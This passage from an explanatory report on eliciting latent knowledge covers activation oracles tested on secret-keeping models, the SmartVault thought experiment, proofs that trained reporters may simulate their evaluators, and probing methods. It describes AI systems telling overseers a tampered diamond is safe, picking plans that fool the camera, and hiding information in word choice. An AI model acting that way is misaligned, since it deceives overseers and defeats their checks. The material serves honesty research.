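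### Reading activations with a second model

If a model cannot report something itself, developers can train another model to read its activations. Karvonen and colleagues call such readers *activation oracles*. They start with a copy of the model they want to study and train it to accept activations as part of a question, for example, "Is this a positive sentiment?" Placeholders in the question mark where the activations go. At each one, the researchers add an activation vector *v* from the original model to the oracle's own activations *h*, after scaling it to the same length:

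*h*′ = *h* + |*h*| *v* / |*v*|.

The oracle trains on about a million examples with known answers. In these examples, it answers questions about the instructions a model received, classifies a text, or predicts the words just before or after the ones that produced the activations. The correct answers come from the text, so nobody has to know what the activations mean.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. Twenty of these models played a version of Taboo, each giving hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method of reading a model's internals. In another test, a model followed instructions that it would not reveal, and the oracle identified them 59 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent. On two of the three secret-keeping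 tasks, the oracles did at least as well as the best methods that use only a model's text.

An oracle can also give a right answer by reconstructing the prompt from the activations and then answering as anyone who had read the prompt would. Researchers call this *text inversion*. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that it makes oracles hard to evaluate, because an oracle that only reconstructs the text can score as well as one that reads other information in the model's internal state.

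One way to tell the two apart is to ask about something that is not in the text. The Taboo prompts don't contain the secret word, so reconstructing them would not reveal it. If each of the 20 models has a different word, an oracle that always guesses the same word will be right about 5 percent of the time. A score of 21 percent is well above that, although the oracle was still wrong about four times out of five.

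Karvonen and colleagues ran a second test of this kind with 100 invented people. They trained models on facts about each person, such as their favourite food and board game. They then gave a model only the words "My name is" followed by one of the names, and asked the oracle about the person. For the three open models, the trained oracle answered correctly about 14 percent of the time, compared with a baseline of about 5 percent for a copy of the model with no training in reading activations. For Claude Haiku 3.5, the oracle reached 35 percent.

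The models that had learned these facts could answer open-ended questions about them more than 80 percent of the time. But when the researchers rephrased the questions as yes-or-no questions, the models did little better than chance. The models seem to have learned to produce each fact in response to certain questions, but not to store it in a form they could use more widely. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the activations may not represent such facts robustly, which would limit what any method of reading them could find.

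An oracle's individual answers are harder to judge than its average score. Karvonen and colleagues did not train their oracles to express uncertainty, so an oracle often gives an answer even when it has little basis for one. To check an answer, an overseer could ask the oracle the same question about activations from a model that lacks the knowledge. If the answer is the same, it is probably a guess.

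### What a separate reader costs

With an oracle, a model doesn't have to be able to report what it knows. An oracle also works on a model that will not cooperate, and it leaves the model's performance unchanged because nobody has to retrain the model. Training an oracle took 10 hours on a single H100 chip for a model with 8 billion parameters, and 90 hours on an H200 for one with 70 billion. This is a tiny fraction of the computation needed to train such models. Developers can reuse an oracle on later versions of the same model, as Karvonen and colleagues did.

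Answering questions takes more computation than it would if the model could report its knowledge directly, because each question requires running the oracle, which is as large as the original model. The extra computation is small if an overseer asks only a few questions about an important plan, but it could roughly double the total for a system that must explain every step.

Finding out whether the oracle is right may take more effort. Researchers could score its answers in the Taboo test because they had chosen the secret words. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports problems with two of the three kinds of training data and suggests using better conversations, activations from several layers, and text that the model itself has written. It predicts that the biggest gains will come from a better training task that needs no human labels. Neither the test scores nor these improvements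 would show an overseer whether to believe an answer about a fact that nobody can check.

When the model is willing to answer, asking it directly may work better than using an oracle. The models that knew about the invented people answered far more open-ended questions correctly than the oracles did. Karvonen and colleagues also found that an oracle could detect when a model was making something up, but that simple prompts also did this well.

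An oracle for the vault's predictor could also fail in the same way as one that reconstructs a prompt. It might recover the forecast footage from the predictor's activations and, like a person watching that footage, answer that the diamond was safe because the footage showed it on the shelf, even if someone had tampered with the camera. This oracle would pass every test in which nobody had touched the camera.

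## Direct translation and human simulation: two ways to answer the same questions

Developers train a reporter by rewarding its answers. If two reporters give the same answer to every training question, the rewards don't favor either one, even if only one would report a theft that the camera missed. The argument that honest answers take a capable system little extra work assumes, as its fourth premise, that training still selects the reporter that reads out the system's beliefs. Christiano and colleagues examined this premise with their story of a diamond vault, the SmartVault.

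### How the SmartVault chooses a plan

The SmartVault's owner can watch the diamond through a camera but does not know how to operate the building's many actuators, so an AI system operates them for him. People rate how good the outcome looks in some of the footage that the system's predictor forecasts, and another model learns to predict their ratings. The system then searches many action sequences and carries out the one with the best predicted rating.

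This procedure never checks whether the diamond is safe. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) describes a thief who tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens and leaves with the stone. The footage looks perfect, so a plan that lets him do this earns a top rating. A system that could stop any thief might still pick that plan, because it searches for footage that people like.

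Extra cameras would make this harder, and Christiano and colleagues think installing them is sensible. But they don't want to rely on cameras alone, because the owner would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from his own security system. They would rather ask the system whether the footage shows what is really happening.

To study that question, they suppose that the predictor is a *Bayesian network*, a set of variables joined by arrows, in which the probabilities for each variable depend on the variables that point to it. One variable stands for the footage so far, one for the actions and one for the later footage. The others can be anything from whether the diamond is in the room to the voltage on a particular wire. The predictor fixes the first two at their known values, calculates the probability of each combination of the remaining variables, and gets its forecast from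 those probabilities. The probabilities must somehow reflect any tampering that shapes the forecast.

The people who write the training answers have a smaller network of their own, with variables such as "the diamond is in the vault". After seeing the footage and the actions, they infer likely values for these variables and use the relevant ones to answer each question.

A real predictor would be much messier. Christiano and colleagues reply that a trained predictor could work this way at least in part, and that a training method meant to work whatever happens inside the predictor must also work in this simple case. They doubt that a messier predictor would make an honest reporter easier to train.

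### The two reporters

Developers train the reporter on easy cases, in which a weak AI operates the vault and the people watching can easily spot any tampering. The hard cases come later, when a stronger AI makes plans that nobody can understand.

A *direct translator* calculates the value of each human variable from the predictor's variables. It then answers the way a person who knew those values would.

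A *human simulator* takes from the predictor only what a person could see: the footage so far, the actions and the forecast footage. It answers with what a person would infer from these. Earlier in 2021, Christiano's *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* had described a similar pair, the "intended policy" and the "instrumental policy".

*Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* gives a formula for what an idealised person would answer:

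HumanAnswer(*q*, ω) = Answer(*q*, P(*s* | O(*s*) = ω)).

Here ω is what the person observes, *s* is a possible course of events in the person's model, and O(*s*) is what the person would observe if *s* happened. The person keeps only the courses of events that fit the observations and weighs them by how likely they seemed beforehand. As before, Answer turns the resulting probabilities into a reply.

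The simulator does the same, with the forecast footage as part of ω. The translator also uses Answer, but gives it the predictor's probabilities, converted into human terms. Both reporters therefore answer in human concepts and can't be told apart by style, but they differ in whose probabilities they report.

### One theft and two answers

In one example, a plan dims the vault's lights for a second. In the dark, a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the camera lens and takes the diamond. The predicted footage shows a flicker and then a diamond on its pedestal. The predictor, which had to account for the photograph to get the footage right, assigns a 97 percent probability to the diamond having left the building. The translator converts this into the human variable for the diamond's location and answers that the diamond is gone.

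The simulator ignores that figure. Say a person would expect beforehand that such a plan keeps the diamond in place 90 percent of the time, and that one plan in a hundred leaves a false picture on the camera, whether or not the diamond is there. A diamond appears on the screen unless the stone is gone *and* the picture is genuine, so the chance of seeing one is

1 − 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.901.

A person who sees a diamond therefore puts the chance that it is really there at 0.9/0.901, or 99.9 percent. The simulator answers that the diamond is safe.

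The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, from a contest for ideas on this problem, compare two situations of this kind in which the footage is identical:

| What the predictor expects | Forecast footage | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | Diamond on its pedestal | "Safe" | "Safe" |
| A thief takes it and fools the camera | Diamond on its pedestal | "Gone" | "Safe" |

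The simulator has to give the same answer in both rows because it uses the same information in both. Its answer doesn't help the owner, who could have reached it by watching the footage himself. If he relies on the simulator to reject bad plans, the system's search will still favour plans that fool him.

A simulator can even state probabilities that nobody holds. Christiano and colleagues imagine an action, such as reading one part of the computer's memory over and over, that can corrupt the camera. Given this action, the predictor assigns a probability of 49 percent to tampering and 1 percent to a successful defence of the diamond. A person who doesn't understand the trick would assign 1 percent to each.

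About half of the predictor's forecasts then show a safe diamond. The person would consider tampering and a successful defence equally likely explanations for each of those. The simulator averages over all the forecasts, so it reports a 25 percent chance of tampering and a 25 percent chance that the diamond is safe. That chance of tampering is half the predictor's estimate and 25 times the person's estimate before seeing any footage. Researchers have considered penalising reporters for odd patterns like this one.

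### What correct labels leave undecided

If people judge 1,000 training cases correctly, the translator and the simulator both match every label, so they have the same *loss*, the penalty that training tries to reduce. A million more such cases would not change that. Which one training produces depends on its *inductive bias*, its tendency to favour one solution over another that fits the data equally well. Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious whether gradient descent, the standard training method, would find the translator or the simulator.

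Friedl and colleagues give an example closer to current practice. Developers train a system to judge whether pieces of code are correct, using a human engineer's verdicts, all of which are right. The system might learn to recognise correct code, or code that the engineer would call correct. The difference appears only when somebody submits code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to find.

### What wrong labels do

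In practice, some labels will be wrong. Suppose that in three of the 1,000 cases a thief swapped the diamond for a glass replica and the person labelling the footage did not notice. If the predictor registered the swaps, the translator reports three replicas and loses a point for each. The simulator repeats the person's mistakes and loses no points, so the training score now favours the simulator.

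Christiano's post *Teaching ML to Answer Questions Honestly* led to a discussion of how close the two losses need to be. One contributor argued that they must be exactly equal, because otherwise training will favor the policy of predicting human answers, which matches the labels even when they are wrong.

Some mistakes are harmless, however. If the person presses the wrong key at random in 2 percent of cases, no reporter can predict when. A translator that is always right then matches 98 percent of the labels, and no other reporter can expect to do better. Friedl and colleagues call mistakes *learnable* when, given what the system observes, the most likely label differs from the most likely truth. By this definition, a person who unpredictably misses replicas makes learnable mistakes if they miss 60 percent but not if they miss 40 percent, because at 40 percent "replica" is still the most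 likely label.

The threshold is lower for reporters that give probabilities. Suppose we score reports about replicas against the labels of the person who misses 40 percent of them, using the same squared error as for the rain forecasts. A translator that is certain it sees a replica has an average loss of 0.40. A simulator that reports a 60 percent chance, matching how often the person says "replica", has an average loss of 0.24. The simulator does better here even when the person's mistakes don't count as learnable.

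Christiano and colleagues see several promising ways to deal with such errors. Developers could compare each answer with an alternative and penalise it only when a person is sure it is worse, so that doubtful cases don't count against the translator. They could train a second AI system to point out how the person might be mistaken. They could also look for the few training examples that most push the reporter toward simulation, and recheck or discard them.

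How careful people must be depends on how much data they need. If 10,000 examples are enough to train an honest reporter, an error rate well below one in 10,000 is low enough. If training takes a billion examples, the rate may have to be about one in a billion. Christiano and colleagues think that people could reach such a rate with enough care, but that taking this care over every example might cost too much.

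Christiano and colleagues also discuss a more pessimistic view from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk. He expects trouble once systems are powerful enough, because the best explanation of which button a person pressed will always include the person. They agree that this is a real problem but treat it as secondary, because training could produce a simulator even with perfect labels.

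### Two impossibility theorems

In 2026, Friedl and colleagues proved theorems about both problems. In their model, a system observes part of its environment, receives a question and gives an answer. An evaluator, which may be a person or an automated check, makes its own best guess. The system earns 1 if its answer matches that guess and 0 otherwise. A system is *robustly capable* in a set of conditions if it earns the highest expected reward in each. An *evaluation simulator*, which extends the human simulator to evaluators that may not be human, always gives the answer the evaluator considers most likely.

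By Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable system is dishonest and is an evaluation simulator. The glass replica illustrates the proof. The most likely label is "diamond", so that answer scores highest, and a robustly capable system must give it. Richens and Everitt showed earlier that such a system's world model is close to the truth, so the system believes the stone is a replica and is dishonest when it answers "diamond".

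This proof applies only to questions on which the evaluator makes learnable mistakes. A system that called replicas diamonds and was honest about everything else would receive just as much reward in training, so the theorem does not show how a capable system would answer questions about a new kind of tampering. The theorem also holds only if training reaches the maximum reward. With three replicas in 1,000 cases, an entirely honest system receives 99.7 percent of the maximum, so training that stops slightly below the maximum could still produce such a system.

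Theorem 5.2 covers feedback that has no errors during training. Suppose the evaluator would make mistakes only in some situation outside the training data. Suppose also that the training strategy is *indifferent* between robustly capable systems, meaning that, as far as the developers know, it could produce any of them. Then the strategy may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest system.

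The proof compares the goal of giving the answer most likely to be true with the goal of matching the evaluator. As long as the evaluator is right, the same answers serve both goals, so a system whose only goal is to match the evaluator is robustly capable throughout training. When the evaluator is wrong, that system gives the wrong answer. If training could produce any robustly capable system, it could produce this one.

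Both theorems keep the simplifying assumption that the system and its developers use the same variables. Friedl and colleagues also assume that each question clearly refers to one of those variables, that the system is never mistaken about what it observes, and that the evaluator has a correct model of the world. They call this last assumption "still overly optimistic". Only Theorem 5.1 needs the conditions of Richens and Everitt's theorem.

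Honesty is easier here than in the SmartVault because the variables are shared and the system has nothing to translate. Training may still fail to select an honest system. The fourth premise can therefore fail even where the fifth, that translation stays easy, holds trivially. Friedl and colleagues say their results also apply to non-agent systems, such as the kind Bengio proposes.

### What the theorems leave open

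Theorem 5.2 rules out only a guarantee that a training method will produce an honest reporter. It would still apply to a method that produced one 999 times out of 1,000, if the developers could not exclude the other outcome. Christiano and colleagues look for methods that work in the worst case, partly because they fear that a method that works for today's systems could fail soon after systems surpass people. For that purpose, one plausible counterexample is enough to reject a method. A developer deciding whether to trust a particular reporter also needs to know how likely it is to be a simulator, and the theorem does not provide that probability.

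Friedl and colleagues say their result rules out certainty for any feedback-based strategy that depends only on the system's behaviour. But a process that rewards only behaviour may not be indifferent between capable systems. Gradient descent starts from a particular network and changes it in small steps, so it may reach some solutions far more often than others. Developers can also add penalties, for example on a reporter's size or running time, to try to favour the translator.

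Some evidence suggests that training has helpful biases. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) cite findings that networks learn simple patterns first and that a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels avoids some of the weaker model's errors. They suggest that if a model already has a clear concept of what the labels are about, the intended rule may be simpler for it to learn than the errors. But the same preference for simplicity can also do harm, because "agree with the user" is a simple rule too, and training will tend to produce it if it explains many of the labels.

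Their own method gives the model a description of how reliable its evaluator is during training. In one experiment, a small language model judged whether a user's one-digit sums were right. It earned 1 point for calling a wrong sum wrong and between 0.5 and 1.5 points for calling it right, depending on how suggestible the evaluator was. The researchers then tested it with a prompt describing an evaluator that was not suggestible at all, a description not used in training. It wrongly agreed with the user 21.6 percent of the time, compared with 47.9 percent for models trained without the descriptions.

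Because the model may learn to simulate its evaluator, this approach trains it to simulate one that nobody can fool. The result was unreliable, since three of the nine training runs did not overcome the model's original tendency to agree. Harris and colleagues also knew exactly how suggestible their evaluator was because they had written the reward themselves, whereas the SmartVault's owner does not know which kinds of tampering he would miss.

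Developers could also use a system's internal states instead of relying only on its answers. In the simplest case Christiano and colleagues consider, a single neuron shows whether the diamond is in the room, and the owner reads it. But another neuron might show whether a *person would think* the diamond is in the room. The two would agree whenever people judge correctly, so the owner would need other evidence to choose between them, such as how each connects to the rest of the network. Choosing is much harder if "the diamond is in the room" corresponds to a complicated function of thousands of neurons, because a flexible enough search can find a function that fits whatever the owner expects.

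Christiano and colleagues would train many reporters with different data and different penalties if they had to protect a powerful system at short notice, and they would reject a plan if any reporter warned of tampering. A good human simulator raises the alarm only when a person would, so an alarm that no person would have raised deserves attention even if it comes from a single reporter. The approach needs only one reporter to notice each problem, but it stops working if training rewards any reporter for raising alarms or for being different. The developers also have to pay for all the reporters.

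### The price of labels that separate the two

The most direct way to favour the translator is to include cases in which the footage is misleading but somebody knows what happened. Christiano and colleagues suggest having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then write the labels. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while the observers check numbers 12, 17 and 90 and conclude nothing is wrong. The translator answers correctly in this case, but a reporter that simulates the observers repeats their mistake.

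A better simulator can still pass, because the observers would understand the operator's trick if she explained it. A reporter that simulates a person thorough enough to check for all 100 weaknesses would match her labels too. It would fail only when the vault's AI used something no person knows, such as an unfamiliar effect in transistors that corrupts the computer's memory. The operator can't include that case in the training data because she doesn't know about it either.

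AI assistants could teach her more physics, but a simulator could then reason like a person who has had the same lessons. To rule that out, the assistants would have to teach people everything the predictor has learned that matters for tampering. Christiano and colleagues see no reason why this should take as little computation as training the predictor. They give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Training a system that could also explain to people why a protein folds as it does might take far more computation.

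The predictor needed its belief about the photograph over the lens to forecast the footage, so forming that belief required no extra computation. Training a reporter to state the belief may require labels from people who understand the trick as well as the predictor does, and producing those labels could cost more than the SmartVault's AI itself.

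## Whether honest translation is simpler or faster than simulating a human

If honesty adds little complexity or computation to a capable system, developers might be able to train for it by penalising reporters that are complex or slow. Correct labels cannot separate the direct translator from the human simulator, but the two reach their answers in different ways, so such a penalty might still favour the translator. The impossibility theorem that Friedl and colleagues proved for error-free feedback does not cover penalties on how a reporter reaches its answers.

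Christiano and colleagues considered several such penalties. In each case, training minimises

(errors on the training questions) + λ × (penalty),

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. They assume that the labels contain no mistakes, so both reporters answer the training questions equally well and the one with the lower penalty wins. They test each idea on paper with a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" looks for a situation where it would fail. The situation has to be possible, but it doesn't have to be likely.

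### Penalising long descriptions

The simplest penalty is on the length of the reporter's description. A simulator needs a model of everything a person knows that affects their answers, plus a procedure for drawing conclusions from it, while a translator only needs definitions, such as which of the predictor's variables correspond to a diamond. Developers could try to widen this difference in length by training a separate reporter for each kind of question. A translator that only locates diamonds needs very few definitions, but a simulator might still need most of the human model, because a person's opinion about the diamond also depends on what they know about cameras and thieves.

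However, the human model stays the same size as the predictor grows, while the definitions may keep getting longer. Suppose the overseer asks how many people are in a room. If the predictor represents the world as solid objects, a person may be fairly easy to define. The definition gets longer if the predictor represents the world as molecules, and longer still if it uses atoms or, beyond that, physical fields. Eventually the definition could become longer than the whole human model, even for a reporter that answers only this one question.

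Christiano and colleagues say this example isn't particularly realistic, and that the definitions couldn't grow forever because the physical world has only finite complexity. But they think other differences between human and AI concepts could have the same effect. They already find it plausible that translation is quite complex for existing neural networks.

A more precise example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three fixed rules. The predictor models every cell. The people in this world see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and infer what objects are present from how the counts change. They know one object, D, as something of size 5 that moves diagonally. To find a D, the translator has to store its exact pattern of cells, whereas the simulator only has to store how a D behaves. As objects get larger, the pattern grows in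 proportion to the number of cells, but the description of behaviour grows more slowly. The translator can therefore be longer than the simulator if the objects are large enough.

Simulating a human may also be easier than it seems, because a predictor that forecasts footage of people already has to model how people behave, and a reporter trained alongside it could reuse that model. Christiano considered this possibility earlier in 2021, but the later report mostly ignores it, because even if a method prevented this reuse, the reporter could still build its own model of a human.

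### An invented crossing point

The same problem can arise with computation. The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a simulator takes 50 million steps to answer a question, whatever predictor it works with. A translator looks up one in every 1,000 of the predictor's variables, at one step each. The table also includes a more efficient translator, whose number of steps grows only with the square root of the number of variables.

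| Variables in the predictor | Simulator | Translator that looks up 1 in 1,000 | More efficient translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 50 million steps | 1 million | about 32,000 |
| 50 billion | 50 million steps | 50 million | about 224,000 |
| 10 trillion | 50 million steps | 10 billion | about 3.2 million |

When the predictor has a billion variables, the first translator needs one-fiftieth as much computation as the simulator, so a penalty on computation favours honesty. The two need equal computation at 50 billion variables. At 10 trillion, the translator needs 200 times as much as the simulator, and the same penalty favours dishonesty. Developers who tested their method only on the smallest predictor would see it work and might not expect it to fail on larger ones. The more efficient translator needs less computation than the simulator until the predictor has 2.5 quadrillion variables,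 so whether the penalty favours honesty depends heavily on how quickly the computation needed for translation grows.

Christiano and colleagues expect that real systems might reach such a point later than this simple picture suggests. In their deliberately crude example, a method works as long as the predictor's network of variables has fewer than a billion parameters. The method might still work for a real AI system with up to a trillion parameters, because most of them would not belong to a unified model of the world.

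### Reusing work the predictor has already done

Translation could take a lot of computation, even if each variable takes very little, because a translator may have to use a great many variables. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor with 10¹³ variables, where answering almost any question might require using a large number of them.

But the amount of computation the simulator needs may not be fixed either. To answer as a person would, it has to find the best explanation for what the person sees, possibly from an enormous number of candidates, and its answers improve with more computation. The predictor has already done its own inference to forecast the footage, and the translator can reuse the results. As predictors become more powerful, they do more of this work for the translator. In the invented example, if the training questions were so hard that a simulator needed a trillion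 steps for each, the first translator would still need 100 times less computation than the simulator if there were 10 trillion variables.

This only helps if developers have training questions that the predictor has already answered, that are hard for a simulator, and that somebody knows the answer to. A simulator only needs to match the labels, not work out everything that follows from what a person knows, which nobody could do. Questions about encrypted messages would be hard for it, but they would probably defeat the translator too, because the predictor couldn't read the messages either. The trusted operator who secretly exploits a weakness in the camera's software might supply some suitable questions. The predictor must have identified the weakness to forecast the footage, but a simulator would have to search for it.

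Translation would also have to be the most efficient way to save time, since other changes to the simulator might save more. Even so, Christiano and colleagues say that this counterexample leaves "much more hope" than the earlier ones, because they cannot rule out a set of questions that gives the translator a large enough advantage. Friedl and colleagues' theorems don't settle the question. They assume that every agent makes the best possible use of its world model, which leaves out differences in computing power.

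### Answering before the footage is complete

Another penalty uses the order of the predictor's calculations, which end with the forecast footage. A simulator needs that footage because a person would base their answer on it, but a translator can read the diamond's location from variables that the predictor calculated earlier. Developers could therefore penalize a reporter for both its own computation and all the computation used to produce the variables it reads.

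For example, suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond. Long after he leaves, the screen rips, and anyone watching can see that something is wrong. The translator can answer "gone" as soon as the predictor has computed that the robber takes the diamond, but the simulator has to wait until the predictor has computed whether the screen rips.

The counterexample is a more careful robber, who first tampers with the camera so that it will always show a safe diamond, and then steals the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. Once he has tampered with the camera, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but he may or may not take it. A reporter can save time by answering "safe" as soon as it establishes either that the diamond is safe or that a person will think so. In training, people know where the diamond is, so this shortcut gives correct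 answers. If it ever saves time there, the penalty favours a reporter that uses it, and that reporter will miss the careful robber's theft.

Such a reporter is dishonest in some cases, but it still has to know how to translate, because it looks for evidence that the diamond really is safe. Christiano and colleagues found this promising because developers who knew which shortcuts a reporter was likely to use could train a translator to score well when combined with those shortcuts, then remove the shortcuts before asking questions that matter. Developers usually wouldn't know the shortcuts in advance, so they might have people learn both the shortcuts and the translator with AI help, keeping the two separable. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible, but less than 50 percent likely, that better penalties would force bad reporters to rely on translation in this way.

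### Two penalties that a simulator might evade

An honest translator is specific to one predictor. It might detect a diamond by checking whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, which would give meaningless answers with any other predictor. A reporter that simulates a human needs only the actions and the footage, so it would work with many predictors. Christiano and colleagues therefore considered penalising reporters for this versatility.

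A simulator could avoid this penalty by storing a description of its own predictor and giving nonsense answers whenever it is attached to a different one. A single random check before each question would be enough, and it takes hardly any computation. The description would be long if the predictor were complicated, but it could be short for a predictor that models physics atom by atom, because a vast number of variables could all follow a few simple laws. However, the predictor also has to describe how the atoms are arranged at the start, including those that make up people, which weakens the counterexample. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this is enough to make the penalty work, but they say the question isn't completely settled.

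Developers could also compare a reporter's answers across situations. Suppose two break-ins are almost identical, but the thief's tampering is visible in only one. A reporter that mentions tampering only in the visible case is probably simulating a person. To avoid detection, a simulator would have to keep its answers consistent across the enormous number of situations that developers could compare, which might take more computation than telling the truth.

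However, the simulator might not need the full predictor to keep its answers consistent. Christiano and colleagues imagine a model twice the size of the human model that can find many of the person's errors. If the predictor is a trillion times the size of the human model, a simulator could run this intermediate model many times and still use less computation than a translator. They call this argument "very far from watertight" and think some consistency check might still give translation a large advantage.

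### Making the honest component pay for itself

Christiano earlier proposed reducing the length that the honest component adds to the system, instead of penalising the dishonest component, which predicts human answers. In his invented example, the world model takes a trillion bits, the honest component 10,000 and the dishonest one 1,000, so the honest component is 9,000 bits longer. But some of its length is redundant, because it describes how language relates to the world, and the world model already describes people who know how to use language. If the system had the honest component first, it could use that component to leave out part of its description of people.

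Suppose the system has both components, and somebody specifies it in two stages. The first stage specifies both components and half of the world model, and takes 500 billion + 11,000 bits. The second specifies the rest of the world model, including the people in it, and allows only versions in which the two components agree on every question in a carefully labelled training set.

Very few models of people would pass this test. If a random one has a 1 in 2¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ chance of using language correctly, the requirement to agree shortens the second stage by 10,000 bits, to 500 billion − 10,000 bits. The total is then a trillion + 1,000 bits, the same as for a system that has only the component that predicts human answers.

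This only removes the honest component's disadvantage. Christiano suggested giving it an advantage by adding a second, more careful way of labelling answers, which would reveal mistakes in the simple one. A component that had learned to predict the simple labels would then get some answers wrong. The calculation also relies on the assumption that a random model of people is about as likely to use language correctly as a random honest component.

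*Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a post based on work with Christiano, describes several problems with the proposal, including that a dishonest system can save bits in the same way. Such a system could leave its entire world model to the second stage and require that model to predict one part of each training example from another. That requirement might already determine nearly everything about the people in the model, including how they talk. Requiring the two components to agree would then save very few additional bits, and the honest component would take more bits to specify than it saved.

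The post tries to fix this by requiring agreement on every possible input, except on questions the people in the model couldn't understand. But a model in which people understand nothing would always pass. If one in a thousand possible models were like this (an invented figure), the requirement could save at most about 10 bits instead of 10,000. The post calls this the "rocks for brains" problem and says it seems "basically fatal" to this version of the proposal.

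Christiano and colleagues later described a broader version. Suppose the predictor represents the world in terms of quarks. The reporter could store a few facts about diamonds instead of a definition in those terms. For example, it could store that diamonds are rare, hard and sparkly and occur in the earth's mantle, and then search for the arrangement of quarks that fits. A few facts might be enough to identify diamonds, while a simulator would still need to contain everything people believe about them. But the search could find a simulator instead, since a simulator's answers would fit these facts too. Christiano and colleagues don't know whether there is a simple way to exclude it.

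### The 2022 prize contest

In the December 2021 report, Christiano gave perhaps a 50 percent chance that researchers could solve the problem even in the worst case, and a 25 percent chance of major progress within a year. The Alignment Research Center then ran a contest in January and February 2022. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, plus 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. To win a prize, a proposal had to overcome all the counterexamples published so far, but this did not mean that it worked. The organisers described further counterexamples to the main groups of winning proposals.

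Some contestants suggested rewarding reporters whose answers change with the predictor's internal state, as a translator's do even when the footage stays the same. The organisers replied that a simulator could use that state as a *random seed*, a number that determines a random choice. It would work out which situations fit what a person sees and how likely the person would think each one, then use the seed to pick one. In the theft in the dark, a person would be 99.9 percent sure that the diamond was safe, so this reporter would say "gone" about once in a thousand times, whether or not the thief had taken it. Its answers would vary with the internal state without revealing anything about the diamond. If simulation is much simpler or faster than translation, it remains so with this step added, so these proposals received honourable mentions at most.

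Another group of proposals would reward a reporter when its answers help a second AI system with a task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. Random answers should be much less useful for this, but a reporter could hide information in its choice of words. Even if developers prevented that, it could hide information in its answers to questions nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Developers could leave out questions unrelated to the vault, but people may also be unable to check whether someone has tampered with the camera. The organisers acknowledged that hiding information this way might be impractical, so they awarded prizes to proposals that failed only if it was feasible.

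One prize-winning proposal was to require similar answers in similar situations. Imagine a series of robberies in which the thief puts up a fake screen in 1 second, then 0.5, then 0.25, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames of the video. The translator's answers hardly change between the ninth attempt and the tenth, but the simulator's answer suddenly switches to "the diamond is safe". The difficulty is measuring similarity. If the predictor represents the world as a list of sentences, adding the word "not" is a tiny change to its internal state but a large change in meaning, so a translator's answers would have to change suddenly too.

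Training a sequence of reporters might preserve honest translation even after simulating a human becomes easier. Developers would begin with a small predictor, for which translation is easier, and enlarge it gradually, penalising only the change in the reporter at each step. Switching to simulation would mean adding a whole human model at once, so updating the translator should always require a smaller change. The organisers compare this to a common view among machine-learning researchers that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest because that takes only small updates.

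This could fail if the predictor develops a completely new way of predicting. In the Game of Life, it might start by tracking individual cells and later begin to track *gliders*, patterns that move across the grid. At first it might hardly use the new method, but an honest reporter would still need a complete new translator for it. Adding a simulator of a person might be simpler, and would probably produce a reporter that is honest about what the predictor represents in the original way and simulates a person for the rest.

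Other contestants suggested training on the judgments of increasingly careful overseers, hoping that the reporter would continue the trend until it told the truth. The organisers objected that the reporter might learn to imitate a more careful overseer who can still be fooled. Developers could number the overseers and ask for answers at a number far beyond any in the training data, but the reporter might treat such a number as an accident. Harris and colleagues face a similar difficulty when they ask their model to answer for an evaluator that nobody can fool.

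*Split Personality Training* (2026) tries to make simulation fail by changing the training data. It argues that if a person who sees only a model's output could have written the data, the model's easiest strategy is to simulate that person. The method therefore uses an AI model to write the data and gives it information that person wouldn't have. It sees two sets of instructions, one designed to bias the answers, and knows which set produced each response. Developers can provide this information because they wrote the instructions, whereas the vault's owner has no such record of what happened to the diamond.

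## Experiments on getting models to report what they know

The counterexamples to training penalties involve hypothetical reporters and vaults. Since 2022, researchers have used real language models to test how much it takes to get an answer that matches what a model knows. Some use a probe to read the answer from the model's activations, while others train the model to answer honestly.

Many of these experiments report a measure called *AUROC*. For a probe that detects truth, it is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. An AUROC far below 0.5 means the probe has picked up something relevant but ranks the statements the wrong way round.

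### Finding beliefs without labels

Developers would save the most if they needed no correct labels at all. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues tried to find a model's beliefs without labels. Their method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

For a question such as "Are cats mammals?", they run the model twice, once with "Yes" after the question and once with "No", and record its activations. They subtract the average activations for each word, so that the probe can't simply detect which word came last. The probe then converts the two sets of activations into probabilities, *p*⁺ that "Yes" is true and *p*⁻ that "No" is true. Training minimises the average over all questions of

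(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always answered 0.5 would achieve that too, so the second term penalises uncertain answers. Answering 0.5 both times gives a loss of 0.25, while answering 0.9 and 0.2 gives a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

Swapping all the probe's answers doesn't change the loss, so CCS sorts statements into two groups without showing which group is true. Burns and colleagues scored both ways of labeling the groups and kept the better one.

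The experiments covered six models and ten datasets, with 600 training questions from most of the datasets. The average accuracies in the table exclude T0, a model already trained on nine of the ten datasets.

| Method | Correct labels in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own answers, adjusted so that each option comes up half the time | None | 67.2% |
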